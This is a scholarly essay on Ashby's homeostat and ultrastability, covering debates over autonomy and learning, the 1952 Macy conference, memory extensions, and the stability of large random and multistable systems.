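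In his reply, *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, Froese accepted Franchi's interpretation but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that living beings are actively goal-directed. He also denied that heteronomy is a neglected alternative. He saw it as central to computationalism, the theory that thinking is a form of computation, and as the reason computationalists have persistently failed to build lifelike agents. The argument from this failure is weak, since people may fail to build something for many reasons. The claim that living beings are active is stronger, because animals do not wait for something to go wrong before they act.

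In *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013), Harvey objected that "passive" was a mistake from the start, because it confuses the steadiness of the essential variables with the behaviour that keeps them steady. Ashby had made the same distinction in the 1952 edition. He conceded that the most impressive thing about living organisms is their tendency to move and change, but answered that some variables can stay constant only because others are vigorously active. He added that this activity matters only so far as it helps to keep those variables constant. On that view, an animal whose essential variables were all safe would have no reason to do anything. Ashby reprinted a classification of animal behaviour by S. J. Holmes that counts play, rest, sleep and basking as adaptive. He left readers to judge whether it agreed with his own definition, and did not say which variable play keeps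 within its limits.

Harvey gets more support from a remark elsewhere in the same edition, where Ashby wrote that the forces of the environment "and even the drift of time" displace the essential variables. An animal's blood glucose, for example, falls because its own tissues use it up. An animal that did nothing would starve even in perfectly calm surroundings, so its disturbances come partly from within and never stop. "Passive" is therefore a poor description of the organisms that Ashby used the homeostat to explain, though it is a fair description of the machine itself, whose magnets can stay at the centre for as long as the power is on.

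Harvey's other distinction, between a purposeless mechanism and a purposeful organism, answers the charge that everything about the homeostat is contingent. The uniselector position that ends the search depends on where the switch happened to be, but it is no accident that this position keeps the magnets within their limits. Similarly, none of the neurons of Ashby's engine-driver has any conception of a train. The distinction shows how a whole can have a purpose that its parts lack, but not that the purpose is the whole's own rather than its builder's.

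Vernon, in *Interpreting Ashby*, suggested that the two sides may have been relying on different editions of *Design for a Brain*. He thought Franchi's interpretation followed directly from the 1960 edition, while the 1952 edition allows the opposite interpretation, compatible with autonomy. He also warned against treating the homeostat as Ashby's final account of homeostasis or as an adequate model of the brain. The 1960 definition of ultrastability gives the environment a prominent part, because the slower feedback runs from the environment to the step-mechanisms. But the 1952 edition does not clearly support the opposite interpretation, because its preface describes both a nervous system marked by accidents and a brain that will be "self-preserving through active and complex behaviour".

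Some of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish adaptivity from autonomy. A system is adaptive if it changes in ways that keep certain variables within limits. Whether it is autonomous depends on how the system and those limits came to exist and what maintains them. Ashby set out to explain adaptivity, and the homeostat can be a good model of it without being autonomous.

### Fixed parts and self-made parts

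The most influential account of biological autonomy is the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s. The standard example is a cell, whose chemical reactions produce the enzymes and membrane that those reactions need to continue. Maturana and Varela proposed that self-production distinguishes living things from everything else.

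Froese and Stewart argued in *Life After Ashby* (2010) that the theory had never fully delivered this because of Ashby's influence. In their view, Maturana and Varela had first stated it in the language of general systems, chiefly exemplified by Ashby's cybernetics, which leaves out what systems are made of. As a result, the theory could not account for several features of life, including that things can go well or badly for an organism. They proposed restricting autopoiesis to chemical systems that produce themselves and stay far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which all their reactions would have run down.

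In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) agreed that the theory of autopoiesis was too abstract, but denied that it derived from Ashby's work. They argued that the historical evidence for the connection is thin, consisting of some shared vocabulary and a couple of quotations. When Maturana mentioned ultrastability in 1970, he was describing the nervous system, not the whole organism. They found the theory closer to the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and the embryologist Paul Weiss.

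Their main argument is that Ashby's mathematics describes how the values of a fixed list of variables change, whereas in a cell the parts themselves come and go, and the way they produce one another lasts. The homeostat has the same four magnets and four uniselectors at the end of a search as at the start. Weiss had drawn a related distinction between a system's operation and its maintenance. By this standard, the homeostat has only operation, and Ashby did the maintenance himself.

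Bich and Arnellos also quote a formula in which Weiss tried to capture what makes a collection of parts a system. The variation of the whole must be much smaller than the sum of the variations of its parts:

*V*ₛ ≪ Σ (*V*ₐ + *V*_b + … + *V*ₙ).

The formula does not separate cells from machines, because a thermostat satisfies it. In changeable weather, the heat that a bath gains from its heater and the heat it loses both vary a good deal, but they nearly cancel, so the temperature hardly moves. Excluding the thermostat requires a further condition, self-production, which the formula does not include.

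In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) apply this criticism to Ashby. They cite the 1952 edition as an example of the view that agency is robust goal-directedness or self-stabilization, and they find that view too permissive. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in a stable or recurrent way, but their standards of success have different origins. A user or designer assigns the function of an ordinary artefact, such as a hammer or a thermostat, whereas the parts of an organism help to maintain the system that keeps those parts working.

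They divide what others call agency into several conditions, three of which bear on the homeostat. Autonomy requires a system to regenerate the structures that constrain its own processes, such as enzymes and membranes. Goal-directedness is maintenance biased towards staying viable. Agency proper requires the system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. The homeostat neither regenerates its structures nor anticipates anything, so it could qualify at most as goal-directed, and only if a magnet's position can count as a condition of viability.

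*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* defends Ashby against this line of attack. In 2006, Barandiaran and Moreno argued that early cybernetics, and the 1943 paper in particular, reduced purpose to external behaviour and feedback, whereas genuine purpose depends on norms internal to the system. Kristina Šekrst replies that Ashby's essential variables already met this requirement, because their limits are internal. But she defines norms as limits that trigger reorganisation when violated, and leaves open where they come from. A relay that closes at 45 degrees satisfies this definition. López-Díaz and Gershenson's objection concerns where an artefact's norms come from, so her definition cannot answer it.

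### What could the machine lose?

Ashby gave the homeostat its goal, but this alone does not show that the goal isn't the homeostat's own. If an outside origin were enough to disqualify a goal, animals would have no goals of their own either. A kitten does not choose the temperature at which its skin burns, and on Ashby's view natural selection forces goals on a species much as an engineer forces them on a machine.

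A more promising difference is what happens after failure. When a cat's essential variables leave their limits, the cat dies. When the homeostat's magnets pass 45 degrees and no setting brings them back, the uniselectors keep stepping until someone turns off the power. The switches wear slightly, and the machine can be started again. Ashby defined essential variables by their close connection with survival, and nothing in the homeostat has that connection. He could have moved the limit from 45 degrees to 30 without helping or harming the machine. Nobody could move a kitten's limits this way, because the temperature that damages its tissues depends on what they are made of.

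A system's goal does not become its own just because the system's existence depends on its essential variables. Ashby's imagined ultrastable pilot depends for its existence on the roll it controls, since a crash would destroy it along with the aeroplane, yet level flight still seems to be the purpose of the people who installed it. Fitting the homeostat with an explosive charge that went off if a magnet stayed out of bounds for a minute would not make its goal its own either, because the machine would behave exactly as before until the explosion. A torpedo, by contrast, destroys itself by reaching its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues called it intrinsically purposeful, but they meant that reaching a goal is part of how it works, not that it has anything to gain.

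Defenders of autonomy can explain why the automatic pilot does not meet their criterion. Keeping the aeroplane level protects the pilot but does not make or repair it. In an organism, the dependence runs both ways, since the liver helps regulate blood glucose and the blood keeps the liver alive.

Self-maintenance is not enough to make a system's goals its own either. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it goes out if it stops doing so. But when a draught threatens it, the flame does not try different ways of burning until one works. The homeostat does something like this, but its continued existence does not depend on its activity. An animal depends on its own activity and also changes that activity when it fails, and the case for saying that its goals are its own rests on this combination.

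Self-maintenance may not be necessary for a system to have goals of its own. A bird that wears itself out feeding its young is pursuing its own goal at the expense of its survival. A patient whose kidneys have failed relies on a dialysis machine to keep his blood within safe limits, but those limits matter to him as much as they would if his kidneys did the regulating. A defender of autonomy would answer that the bird and the patient are still living bodies, and that only the system as a whole, not each of its goals, has to be self-maintaining. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the theory, because we could then use self-maintenance to identify which systems can have goals of their own, but not which goals those are.

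In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama offer a way to fill this gap without tracing every standard back to survival. They find the standards for behaviour in how an agent's goals and habits of action depend on one another, so that failure shows up as a lack of coordination among them. Their main example is an error infants make in a well-known experiment. After finding a toy several times in one place, an infant may keep reaching there even after watching someone hide it in another. The error puts the infant in no danger, but it is a failure because an established habit of reaching conflicts with the goal of getting the toy.

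The homeostat does not do much better by this standard. Each relay responds only to its own magnet, and no unit's limit depends on what the other three are doing, although a setting that suits one magnet may drive another past its limit. For a limit to matter to the machine in the stronger, biological sense, the machine's valves and relays would have to keep wearing out, and it would have to be able to make new ones only while its magnets stayed within bounds.

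## Does the homeostat learn?

The homeostat does learn in one modest sense. Ashby remarked in 1952 that "learning" and "memory" had almost as many definitions as authors, but he found a common theme in them, that past experience has changed the organism's behaviour. This is too broad, because a car also behaves differently after an accident. Most psychologists therefore counted a change as learning only if the later behaviour was better adapted than the earlier.

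The homeostat passes this test. After the operator reversed a connection in the ring of three units, the machine reached a setting that made the magnets stable again. The setting lasted, so later pushes would produce the same new pattern of movement. Ashby called this an elementary feature of memory. He claimed only "rudimentary" learning and said he was not proposing a theory of learning or memory.

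### Trial and error

Ashby described the way an ultrastable system finds its settings as trial and error, which he defined in five parts:

1. The organism makes trials only when something "dissatisfies" or "irritates" it.
2. Each trial lasts for a finite time.
3. The trials go on for as long as the irritation does.
4. A new trial is different from the last one, but has no special relation to it and is no better.
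5. The process stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation.

The homeostat fits all five. The irritation is a magnet beyond 45 degrees, and each uniselector position is a trial lasting a few seconds.

Ashby also argued that any animal that adapts by trial and error in this sense must be ultrastable. Its behaviour changes from one regular pattern to another, so it must contain step-functions, which change only at critical states. By the first part of the definition, these changes happen only when something has disturbed the animal, so the critical states must lie between its normal condition and the limits of its essential variables.

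This argument depends on Ashby's definition of trial and error. An animal whose tenth attempt made use of what went wrong in the first nine would not be using trial and error in his sense, so the argument would not apply to it. The definition also limits what the homeostat can learn. No trial builds on an earlier one, so the machine cannot improve during a search. It also makes trials only when something has gone wrong, so it cannot explore at other times.

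### Punishment and reward

In Ashby's terms, to punish an animal is to stimulate its senses strongly enough to change step-functions in its nervous system. If an owner punishes a dog whenever it jumps into a chair, the step-function values that lead to jumping will probably change, while values that keep the dog on the floor will last. Punishment need not come from a person. Ashby's example was a pike in an aquarium that hit a sheet of glass every time it dashed at the minnows on the other side. In each case the punished act leads to a critical state, as it did when Ashby trained the homeostat.

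Ashby added that stopping the punishment after the right action matters as much as giving it after the wrong one. An experiment by Culler and colleagues shows this. They sounded a tone and then shocked a dog's leg, whatever the dog did. After a few sessions the tone alone made the dog struggle and pull back its leg. They then changed the rule so the shock followed the tone only if the dog did not raise its foot. The struggling quickly narrowed to a simple, precise lift of the leg. The new rule added feedback, because the dog's behaviour now determined whether the shock came.

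Reward was harder for Ashby to explain. He noted that it usually means supplying something, such as food or a way of escape, whose absence would act as a punishment. On this view, feeding a hungry animal ends a punishment, and the settings in force at that moment survive. But Ashby knew of an experiment that complicated this, in which dogs had an opening in the gullet, so the water they drank never reached the stomach. After some hours without water, they drank roughly the amount they lacked and then stopped. Their bodies were still short of water, so they can't have stopped because the shortage had been corrected.

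Ashby concluded that mammals have specialised mechanisms that nobody could deduce from basic principles. He left these aside and assumed that training by reward was not essentially different from training by pain.

One important difference is that success has no effect on the homeostat, because the relay stays open and the uniselector stays where it is. The machine therefore can't favour the better of two settings that both keep the magnets within bounds. In the earlier two-unit example, with the operator's connection at −2, uniselector values of 0.4 and −0.4 are both stable. At 0.4, the swings after a push shrink by half about every 0.7 units of time. At −0.4, a deviation eventually takes about 6.6 units to halve. A trainer who preferred the quicker return couldn't reward it, and could only punish the slower one by driving a magnet past its limit.

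### The defects that Ashby conceded

In the 1952 edition, Ashby divided the machine's failures into those that animals share, which he counted in favour of his theory, and those they do not.

One failure the homeostat shares with animals is that it cannot avoid a sudden lethal state, like the one that released the spring in Ashby's imagined homeostat. It cannot learn from a danger that gives no warning and leaves no second chance. Ashby thought hunters exploited this weakness in animals. A stalking cat avoids alarming its prey until the last possible moment, and people who poison vermin must make sure the first dose kills.

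The delay between trials must also be the right length. Too short a delay wastes good settings, and too long a delay lets a bad one do serious damage. Ashby had little doubt that animals often make both mistakes.

Ashby set the homeostat's delay at two or three seconds, which suited its magnets, but the machine could not detect that a different environment needed a longer delay. Suppose an animal tries a new food every hour, and one of the foods makes it ill six hours later. A mechanism like the homeostat's would reject whichever food the animal was eating when the illness began, instead of the one that caused it.

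Animals do not share the homeostat's other two defects, so Ashby could not excuse them in the same way. The first is that the machine has no degrees of success. In the single-unit trial, after the second reversal, three settings failed completely and the fourth succeeded completely. A puppy, by contrast, gets steadier on its legs day by day.

The second is that new adaptations usually destroy old ones. If the homeostat adapts to environment A, then to environment B, and then returns to A, it has to search again from the beginning. Ashby pointed out that learning two times three does not make a child forget two times two.

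The single unit's search through four settings also shows this defect, because the operator had only restored the unit's original polarity. The components that had worked at the beginning were still connected to the uniselector, but nothing in the machine recorded which of the 25 positions they occupied. The switch just moved from one position to the next until one worked.

### The Macy conference

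Ashby presented the homeostat in New York on 20 March 1952, at the ninth of ten cybernetics conferences sponsored by the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation. The transcript of his session appears as *Homeostasis* in a collected edition of the proceedings. Malapi-Nelson (2015) quotes it at length in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*.

Ashby began by representing the environment as an operator, *E*, which converts the organism's actions into effects on the organism. The brain's task is to become the inverse operator, *E*⁻¹. If no inverse exists, the organism can't find a solution and dies. Ashby asked whether *E* could be rigorously defined in a system with delays and strongly non-linear behaviour. Julian Bigelow, the engineer who had written the 1943 paper about purpose with Rosenblueth and Wiener, answered "In general, no", but the logician Walter Pitts was certain that it could.

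The homeostat does not achieve an inverse in the literal sense. In the two-unit example, a uniselector value of 0.3 works for both of the operator's connections, and a single number can't be the inverse of both.

Much of the argument was about random search. The zoologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked whether Ashby thought the random searching of lower animals was comparable to the uniselector. Ashby said he did. Hutchinson replied that nothing in the machine clearly suggested the way invertebrates behave, and Bigelow agreed. Bigelow also conceded that the machine might be "a beautiful replica of something", but he could not tell what.

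Hutchinson was thinking of an ant looking for sugar cubes on a table. Ashby answered that an organism whose life is threatened takes steps to return to normal, and that this requires some sort of random trial. Henry Quastler, a physician, suggested that Ashby surely would not claim random searching was the *only* way for an organism to find a favourable condition. Ashby replied, "I don't know of any other way an organism can do it."

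Bigelow also questioned whether finding an equilibrium at random was comparable to learning. In a 2016 article on the homeostat, Venturelli reports that the historian John Johnston considered this the audience's main criticism. Venturelli also cites Jean-Pierre Dupuy's account, in which Quastler, Pitts and Bigelow asked sarcastically whether Ashby thought random search, or even Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid), was the best way for an organism to find new solutions. In the transcript, however, Quastler's remark reads more like an offer of help.

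Venturelli defends the homeostat as an existence proof. On this interpretation, Ashby meant to show that a machine could produce behaviour that appears purposeful. He did not mean its random switching to show directly how organisms adapt. This is a good reason to value the machine, but the interpretation doesn't fit Ashby's reply to Quastler, which was a claim about organisms.

In his book, Ashby defined learning as a lasting change for the better, however the machine arrived at it, so he could call the result learning without settling the dispute about randomness. Malapi-Nelson thinks the audience had little room to object, because cybernetics judged both animals and machines by their behaviour. The 1943 paper had defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings.

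But Bigelow could have accepted that standard and still denied that the homeostat learns. How quickly a machine readapts to a familiar environment is also a fact about its behaviour, which an observer could time without opening the case. Random search need not rule out learning either. Someone who has forgotten the number of a combination lock may find it by trying numbers at random. Whether she has learned it depends on whether she can open the lock the next day without guessing again.

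### Three tests of learning

The homeostat passes the test of lasting beneficial change. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (Li, 2026) likewise describes the homeostat's settings as memory, because they persist after the disturbance that started the search ends. But the test is easy to pass, since the river that cuts itself a bigger channel passes it too.

A stricter test is whether the machine succeeds faster when it meets the same problem again. Capehart used "learning" to mean this shorter adaptation time for repeated inputs, and "memory" to mean the accumulation of adaptations. The single unit never gets faster. If half of its settings have the right sign, a search takes two trials on average, whether it follows the first reversal or the hundredth.

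The two-unit machine is more complicated because some of its settings suit both environments. Suppose it has adapted to an operator's connection of −2, and the operator then alternates between 2 and −2. The chance that the machine has to search is one in three at the first change, one in nine at the second, and one in 27 at the third. The chance falls because each search has two chances in three of ending at a setting that suits both connections, and once the machine has found one, it does not need to search again.

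Averaged over many such machines, the number of trials falls with practice, much as in an ordinary learning curve. It falls because searches become rarer. A search still takes 4/3 trials on average, as it did at the beginning. The machine has found a single response that works in both environments, as happened in Ashby's trial with alternating environments, rather than learning a separate response for each. Ashby recognised that this was not a general solution, because a setting that suits many environments would take far too long to find.

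The remaining test is generalisation, or success in new cases. The homeostat generalises well to new pushes. In the two-unit example, a setting that corrects one small push will correct any other small push, because stability does not depend on which magnet the operator moves or in which direction.

The homeostat generalises to a new environment only when the settings that suit the old and new environments overlap. If the operator changes the hand-set connection to −5, only uniselector values above −0.2 are stable, and a machine with a random setting has a 40 per cent chance of being unstable. The chance is 20 per cent for a machine that has already adapted to −2, because many of the settings that suit −2 also suit −5, but about 53 per cent for one that has adapted only to 2. Experience therefore helps in a similar environment but does harm in an opposite one. The machine cannot detect which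 kind of environment it is in until a magnet reaches the limit.

### Adding a memory

In the 1960 edition, Ashby worked out what a machine would need to keep its old adaptations. The step-mechanisms that hold one adaptation must not change while the machine deals with a different problem. He therefore proposed dividing them into separate sets, with a gating mechanism that connects one set for each recurring situation and isolates the rest.

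For the single unit, this would mean two uniselectors, one for each polarity. The unit would search once with each. After that, every reversal would reconnect the uniselector that already held a suitable value, so the unit would not have to search again. However, the gate would need a signal indicating which situation the machine is in. The original homeostat has no such signal, since reversing a connection affects its magnets but does not separately indicate the polarity.

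In 1967 Capehart added memory and learning to a computer simulation of the homeostat, aiming to remove two of the faults that Ashby had admitted: the machine did not accumulate adaptations, and it did not adapt faster to repeated inputs. One version of the program could recognise patterns in its input, and another had both memory and learning. Capehart ran the modified machine with its memory initially empty, with its memory already stocked, and after a training sequence, then applied it to a simulated ecological system.

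A memory does not shorten the first search. In Capehart's nine ten-unit runs, the basic homeostat never adapted to training, so a memory would have had no successful setting to store.

Li applied ultrastability to associative memory, in which a program recovers a complete pattern from a partial or noisy version. The program keeps a separate store for each context (a group of related patterns) and sends each input to the store it most resembles. As long as the error stays moderate, only that store adjusts. If the error rises sharply above its recent level and crosses a high threshold, the program switches to an existing store that matches the input, if there is one. Otherwise, it freezes the current store to prevent overwriting and opens a new one. It also merges stores that have become nearly identical.

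The program does not make another such change until the error has fallen below a second, lower threshold. If the gap between the two thresholds is too narrow, random noise could make the program switch back and forth. In one of Li's tests, the program made 22 false switches when the gap was half the width the theory required, and none when it was twice the required width.

The high threshold corresponds to the homeostat's 45-degree limit. When the homeostat crosses that limit, it replaces its current setting with the next one on the switch. Li's program first looks for a suitable store among those it already has, and it keeps the old store whether or not it finds one. A new store also adjusts itself to the inputs it receives, so the program does not have to find the store's contents by blind trials.

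Li first tested the program on four clearly separate contexts of eight patterns each, presented one after another. It finished with exactly four stores in all eight runs. Li reports that it scored 0.93 for retention of the first context, compared with 0.14 for a single store with room for only eight patterns. In another test, the program learned 40 memories in sequence. Its retention of the first memory stayed at about 0.82 throughout, while that of a single shared network fell from 0.82 to 0.48. The program's retention stayed steady largely because its design prevents later learning from altering a frozen store.

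The closest test to Ashby's case of A, then B, then A again was harder for the program. One of four contexts disappeared for 600 steps and then came back. Li compared the program with a version that could not recognise old contexts and opened a new store after every error once a short warm-up had ended. These are the averages over 15 runs:

| Measure | With recognition | Without recognition |
|---|---|---|
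| Stores at the end | 14.6 | 67.3 |
| Stores used for the returning context | 10.4 | 53.3 |
| Recall of the returning context | 0.681 | 0.600 |

Recognition greatly reduced the number of stores the program opened, but it still opened more than three times as many stores as there were contexts. It spread the returning context over about ten stores, and recall improved modestly. Li acknowledges the duplication and claims an advantage in retention and in choosing the number of stores, but not in the accuracy of recall.

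Recognition also failed when the contexts changed too quickly. With three contexts, two of them drifting, the program kept the correct three stores up to a drift rate of about 0.01 on Li's scale. Above roughly that rate, it could no longer distinguish a changed context from a new one and began adding stores.

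## Why does the method fail in large systems, and what did Ashby propose?

A memory can store only settings that a machine has already found, and a large machine may never find the first one. In the 1952 edition, Ashby called this the homeostat's most serious difficulty. An ultrastable system keeps a stable field once it reaches one, but an animal cannot wait indefinitely for one, so Ashby wrote that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure".

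### Waiting for everything at once

In the two-unit example, a search took 1/*p* trials on average, where *p* is each setting's chance of success. This is because a failed trial leaves the machine where it began, so the average, *m*, satisfies

*m* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*m*, so *m* = 1/*p*.

This is harmless when *p* is a half or three-quarters. It becomes a problem when one setting has to satisfy several conditions, because the chances multiply. Ashby imagined a machine in which one setting in ten suits any given environment, and which takes an average of one second to find it. If the setting has to suit *N* environments, and the chances are independent, only one in 10^*N* will do, and the average search takes 10^(*N* − 1) seconds. Three environments take 100 seconds, and twenty take 3.2 billion centuries.

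The result for twenty depends heavily on the chances being independent. If each environment after the first ruled out only half of the remaining settings, the search would take about six days. Environments can also conflict. In the earlier two-unit example, three-quarters of the settings suit each of the operator's two connections, but only half suit both, compared with the nine-sixteenths expected if the chances were independent.

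Adding units also makes the search much longer. The homeostat's four uniselectors have 390,625 combinations, and trying each for three seconds would take about two weeks. With eight uniselectors, it would take about 14,500 years.

For a larger case, Ashby took 1,000 variables and gave each an even chance of becoming stable in any one second. He compared three ways in which they might all become stable. His figures for two of them do not follow from his own formulas:

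| How the variables settle | Ashby's formula | His 1952 figure | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/*p*^*N* | 3 × 10^291 centuries | 3.4 × 10^291 centuries |
| One after another | *N*/*p* | about 8 minutes | about 33 minutes |
| Independently, side by side | about 1/*p* | about half a second | about 11 seconds |

He seems to have multiplied by *p* where he should have divided, which gave him 500 seconds instead of 2,000, and half a second instead of 2. Even 2 seconds is only the average for a single variable, and the slowest of a thousand takes longer. Each variable has a 1/2^*t* chance of still being unstable after *t* seconds, so about one of the thousand is left after ten seconds, and the last takes about 11 seconds on average to settle. These corrections don't change the conclusion, because settling all the variables at once still takes more than 10^297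 times as long as either alternative.

Ashby also imagined someone watching traffic for number plates that end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If ten cars in a row must show the digits in order, the average wait is 10 billion cars. If the watcher can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, the average wait is 100 cars (Ashby wrote "about fifty"). Crystals grow in the same piecemeal way. Even the smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules, and it could never form if they all had to arrive in the right positions at the same time.

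The quick methods work only if whatever has already succeeded stays in place, as a molecule that has joined a crystal does while the others arrive. In a fully connected homeostat, the next magnet to run away can push a settled magnet past its limit, and then the settled magnet's uniselector moves too.

### How likely is a random system to be stable?

The calculation with 1,000 variables assumed a chance of one half for each. In a real system the chance depends on how the connections combine, which Ashby examined in an appendix to the 1952 edition. A linear system of *n* variables has *n* values of λ, the growth rates from the two-unit example, and a deviation dies away only if all of them have negative real parts. Ashby filled square tables with random connection values and asked how often this would happen. He believed nobody had solved the problem, even for the simplest distributions.

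With two variables, one system in four is stable if positive and negative values are equally likely. The proportion rises to three in four if each variable tends to return to its resting value when left alone. The product of the two self-effects is then positive, and the system is stable as long as the product of the two cross-connections is smaller. The cross-connections' product is negative half the time, and when it is positive, it is smaller than the self-effects' product about half the time.

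For larger systems, Ashby drew whole numbers between −9 and 9 from a published table of random numbers and applied the Hurwitz test. The time this took grew roughly as the fifth power of the number of variables, which limited the size of the systems he could test. He admitted that the results "prove little", but suggested assuming that a large system is unstable until there is evidence otherwise. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971), in *On the synthesis of general systems*, extended his work and found that the probability of stability falls exponentially as variables are added.

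Ashby's student Mark Gardner varied the number of connections as well as the number of variables. In *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968), he used a computer to generate random systems of up to ten variables. Each variable tended to return to equilibrium on its own, with a strength between 0.1 and 1. The strengths of the connections between variables ranged from −1 to 1, and Gardner controlled what proportion were zero.

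In small systems, stability became steadily more likely as he removed connections. From about seven variables upwards, the change was abrupt. With ten variables, almost every system was unstable until about 85 per cent of the possible connections were missing, and almost every system was stable beyond that. Three systems in four were stable when 37 per cent of the connections were missing with three variables, 74 per cent with six and 83 per cent with ten.

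These systems can be unstable only if they contain a loop. Gardner gave the example of three variables in which the third affects the other two, the second affects the first, and nothing acts in the opposite direction. The third variable settles because nothing disturbs it. The second settles once the third has stopped disturbing it, and then the first settles too. The system is stable however strong these connections are. Removing connections at random makes loops rarer, and so makes instability less likely.

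Gardner and Ashby published a short paper on the question in 1970, and two years later the ecologist Robert May answered it for large systems. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, gives his condition as

*d* > σ√(*nC*),

where *d* is the strength of each variable's own tendency to return, σ is the standard deviation of the connection strengths, *n* is the number of variables and *C* is the proportion of possible connections that are present. *Complex systems in Ecology* (2022) describes the boundary as a phase transition, with systems on the stable side of it stable with high probability. May gave no proof, according to Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi, in *Dynamical Behaviour of a Large Complex System*, who supplied limit theorems for systems of this kind.

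The product *nC* is roughly the number of other variables that act on each one. If *d* and σ stay the same, the condition therefore limits how many connections each variable can receive, however large the system is. Gardner had guessed that the necessary proportion of missing connections might level off at about 90 per cent. May's formula implies that it keeps rising towards 100 per cent as the system grows, although the total number of permitted connections also grows.

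Uniselector values spread evenly between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.58. By the formula, each magnet in a homeostat with 100 fully connected units would need a tendency to return of at least 5.8, but a uniselector could supply at most 1. Even if every unit had that maximum, each could take inputs from only about three others.

Allesina and Tang (2012) later showed in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* that the kind of connection matters as well as the number. Predator–prey relations, in which one species gains from the other's loss, stabilise a system, while competition and mutual benefit destabilise it. In Thorne's summary, their condition for predator–prey systems multiplies the right-hand side of May's condition by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two connections in a pair. If ρ is −0.5, the tendency to return needs to be only half as strong.

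Thorne explains the effect by splitting each pair of connections into a shared part and an opposed part. The opposed parts cancel when we calculate whether the sum of the squared deviations is growing. In the two-unit example, let *a* = 2 and *b* = −2. Then

d(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/d*t* = 2*x*₁(−*x*₁ + 2*x*₂) + 2*x*₂(−*x*₂ − 2*x*₁) = −2(*x*₁² + *x*₂²).

The terms that contain both magnets disappear, and the deviations shrink as fast as they would with no connection. A system of any size could be connected this way, so size alone does not make a system unstable. The homeostat could reach such an arrangement only by luck, because separate uniselectors set the two halves of each pair. Ashby's presumption of instability is therefore sound for the systems he was discussing, which are connected at random.

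### Parts that are independent for a time

Ashby concluded that he had made the problem harder than necessary by assuming that every variable always affected every other, not that ultrastability itself was wrong. Skilled behaviour also requires some variables to change without disturbing others. A learner driver changing gear may veer towards the pavement, whereas an experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering.

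Ashby's simplest remedy was a whole made of many small, independent ultrastable systems, which he called iterated systems. He found an example in G. Parker's experiment on a sea anemone. Parker fed the animal on one side of its mouth, alternating pieces of meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side rejected the paper, but those on the other side still accepted it and had to go through the same process. A whole made of such parts adapts gradually, keeps the adaptations it has made, and settles in a time closer to 11 seconds than to 10^291 centuries. However, it cannot co-ordinate its parts, because they do not affect one another.

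Ashby wanted something in between, so he needed a definition of independence. He called variable A independent of variable B if changing only B's starting value makes no difference to what A does. Physical separation is not a reliable guide, since a radio responds to a distant transmitter while two wires held together by an insulator may not affect each other. He proved that two parts of a system are independent if and only if the variables between them stay constant. A surgeon can isolate the lower spinal cord from the brain by cutting the cord, but freezing or anaesthetising a segment works equally well because the segment then stops varying.

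A wall of constant variables can also be temporary. Ashby used the name *part-function* for a variable that is constant at some times and changes at others, such as the pressure on a brake pedal during a journey. Thresholds readily produce part-functions. For example, a nerve cell that responds only when its input passes a certain level stays constant below that level, which keeps the input from affecting whatever lies beyond the cell.

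The benefit follows from a theorem in the 1952 edition. Ashby measured the difficulty of stabilising a system by the proportion of its possible settings that fail. A system of *N* part-functions, of which *k* are active on average, is about as hard to stabilise as a system of *k* variables that are always active, because the inactive variables act as a fixed background and can be left out.

For instance, if only ten of the 1,000 variables are active at a time, and each has an even chance of settling in any given second, all ten will settle at once after an average of 2^10 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Settling all hundred groups of ten one after another would take about 28 hours. This assumes that the groups share no variables and that each keeps its settings while the others search.

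Ashby combined these pieces in the *multistable system*, which he defined in 1952 as many ultrastable systems joined through their main variables, all of which are part-functions. A step-function in one subsystem changes only when that subsystem's own variables reach critical states, and its new value directly affects only that subsystem. When two subsystems are active and everything around them is constant, each acts as the other's environment. They search until they are stable together, as the homeostat and its operator did.

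Ashby demonstrated part of this with three units of the homeostat. Unit 1 was connected to units 2 and 3, and bars across the troughs stopped magnets 2 and 3 from moving to one side, so unit 1 interacted only with unit 2 when its magnet was on one side of the centre and only with unit 3 when it was on the other. Unit 1's uniselector controlled the effects it received from both. The first new position made units 1 and 2 stable together but left 1 and 3 unstable. The second did the reverse, the third also failed, and the fourth made both pairs stable. If only the signs of the two connections mattered, one position in four would make both pairs stable, so finding one by chance would take four changes on average.

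The trial also shows a limit of the remedy. Unit 1 needed a single position that worked with two partners, and Ashby pointed out that this is the same requirement as suiting two environments. If a setting has a 50% chance of working with each partner, a subsystem with four partners will need to try 16 settings on average, and one with twenty will need to try about a million. Making the contacts temporary does not help, because the setting must eventually work with every partner. The multistable system avoids a long search only if each part interacts with few others.

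Ashby identified one process that reduces the number of contacts. In another trial, he connected unit 1 to unit 2 through unit 2's uniselector and repeatedly pushed magnet 1 by the same amount. Whenever the push drove magnet 2 past its limit, the uniselector moved. After the fourth change, the connection was so weak that magnet 2 hardly responded, and the uniselector stayed at that setting. Subsystems that keep disturbing one another will therefore tend to become insulated. Ashby conceded that this divides the whole into separate parts and adds nothing to their co-ordination, which is needed in complex environments.

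### Does the environment have to come in parts?

An animal can divide its problems into parts only if its surroundings do not keep joining them together. Ashby argued that most surroundings meet this condition. He went through the biologist H. S. Jennings's account of an hour in the life of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond animal. It meets the water's surface, a crushed plant stem, a stone and a mass of bacteria, and each affects it for a while and then stops. Similarly, a driver on an empty road can practise steering without thinking about the gears, although the two interact at a sharp corner.

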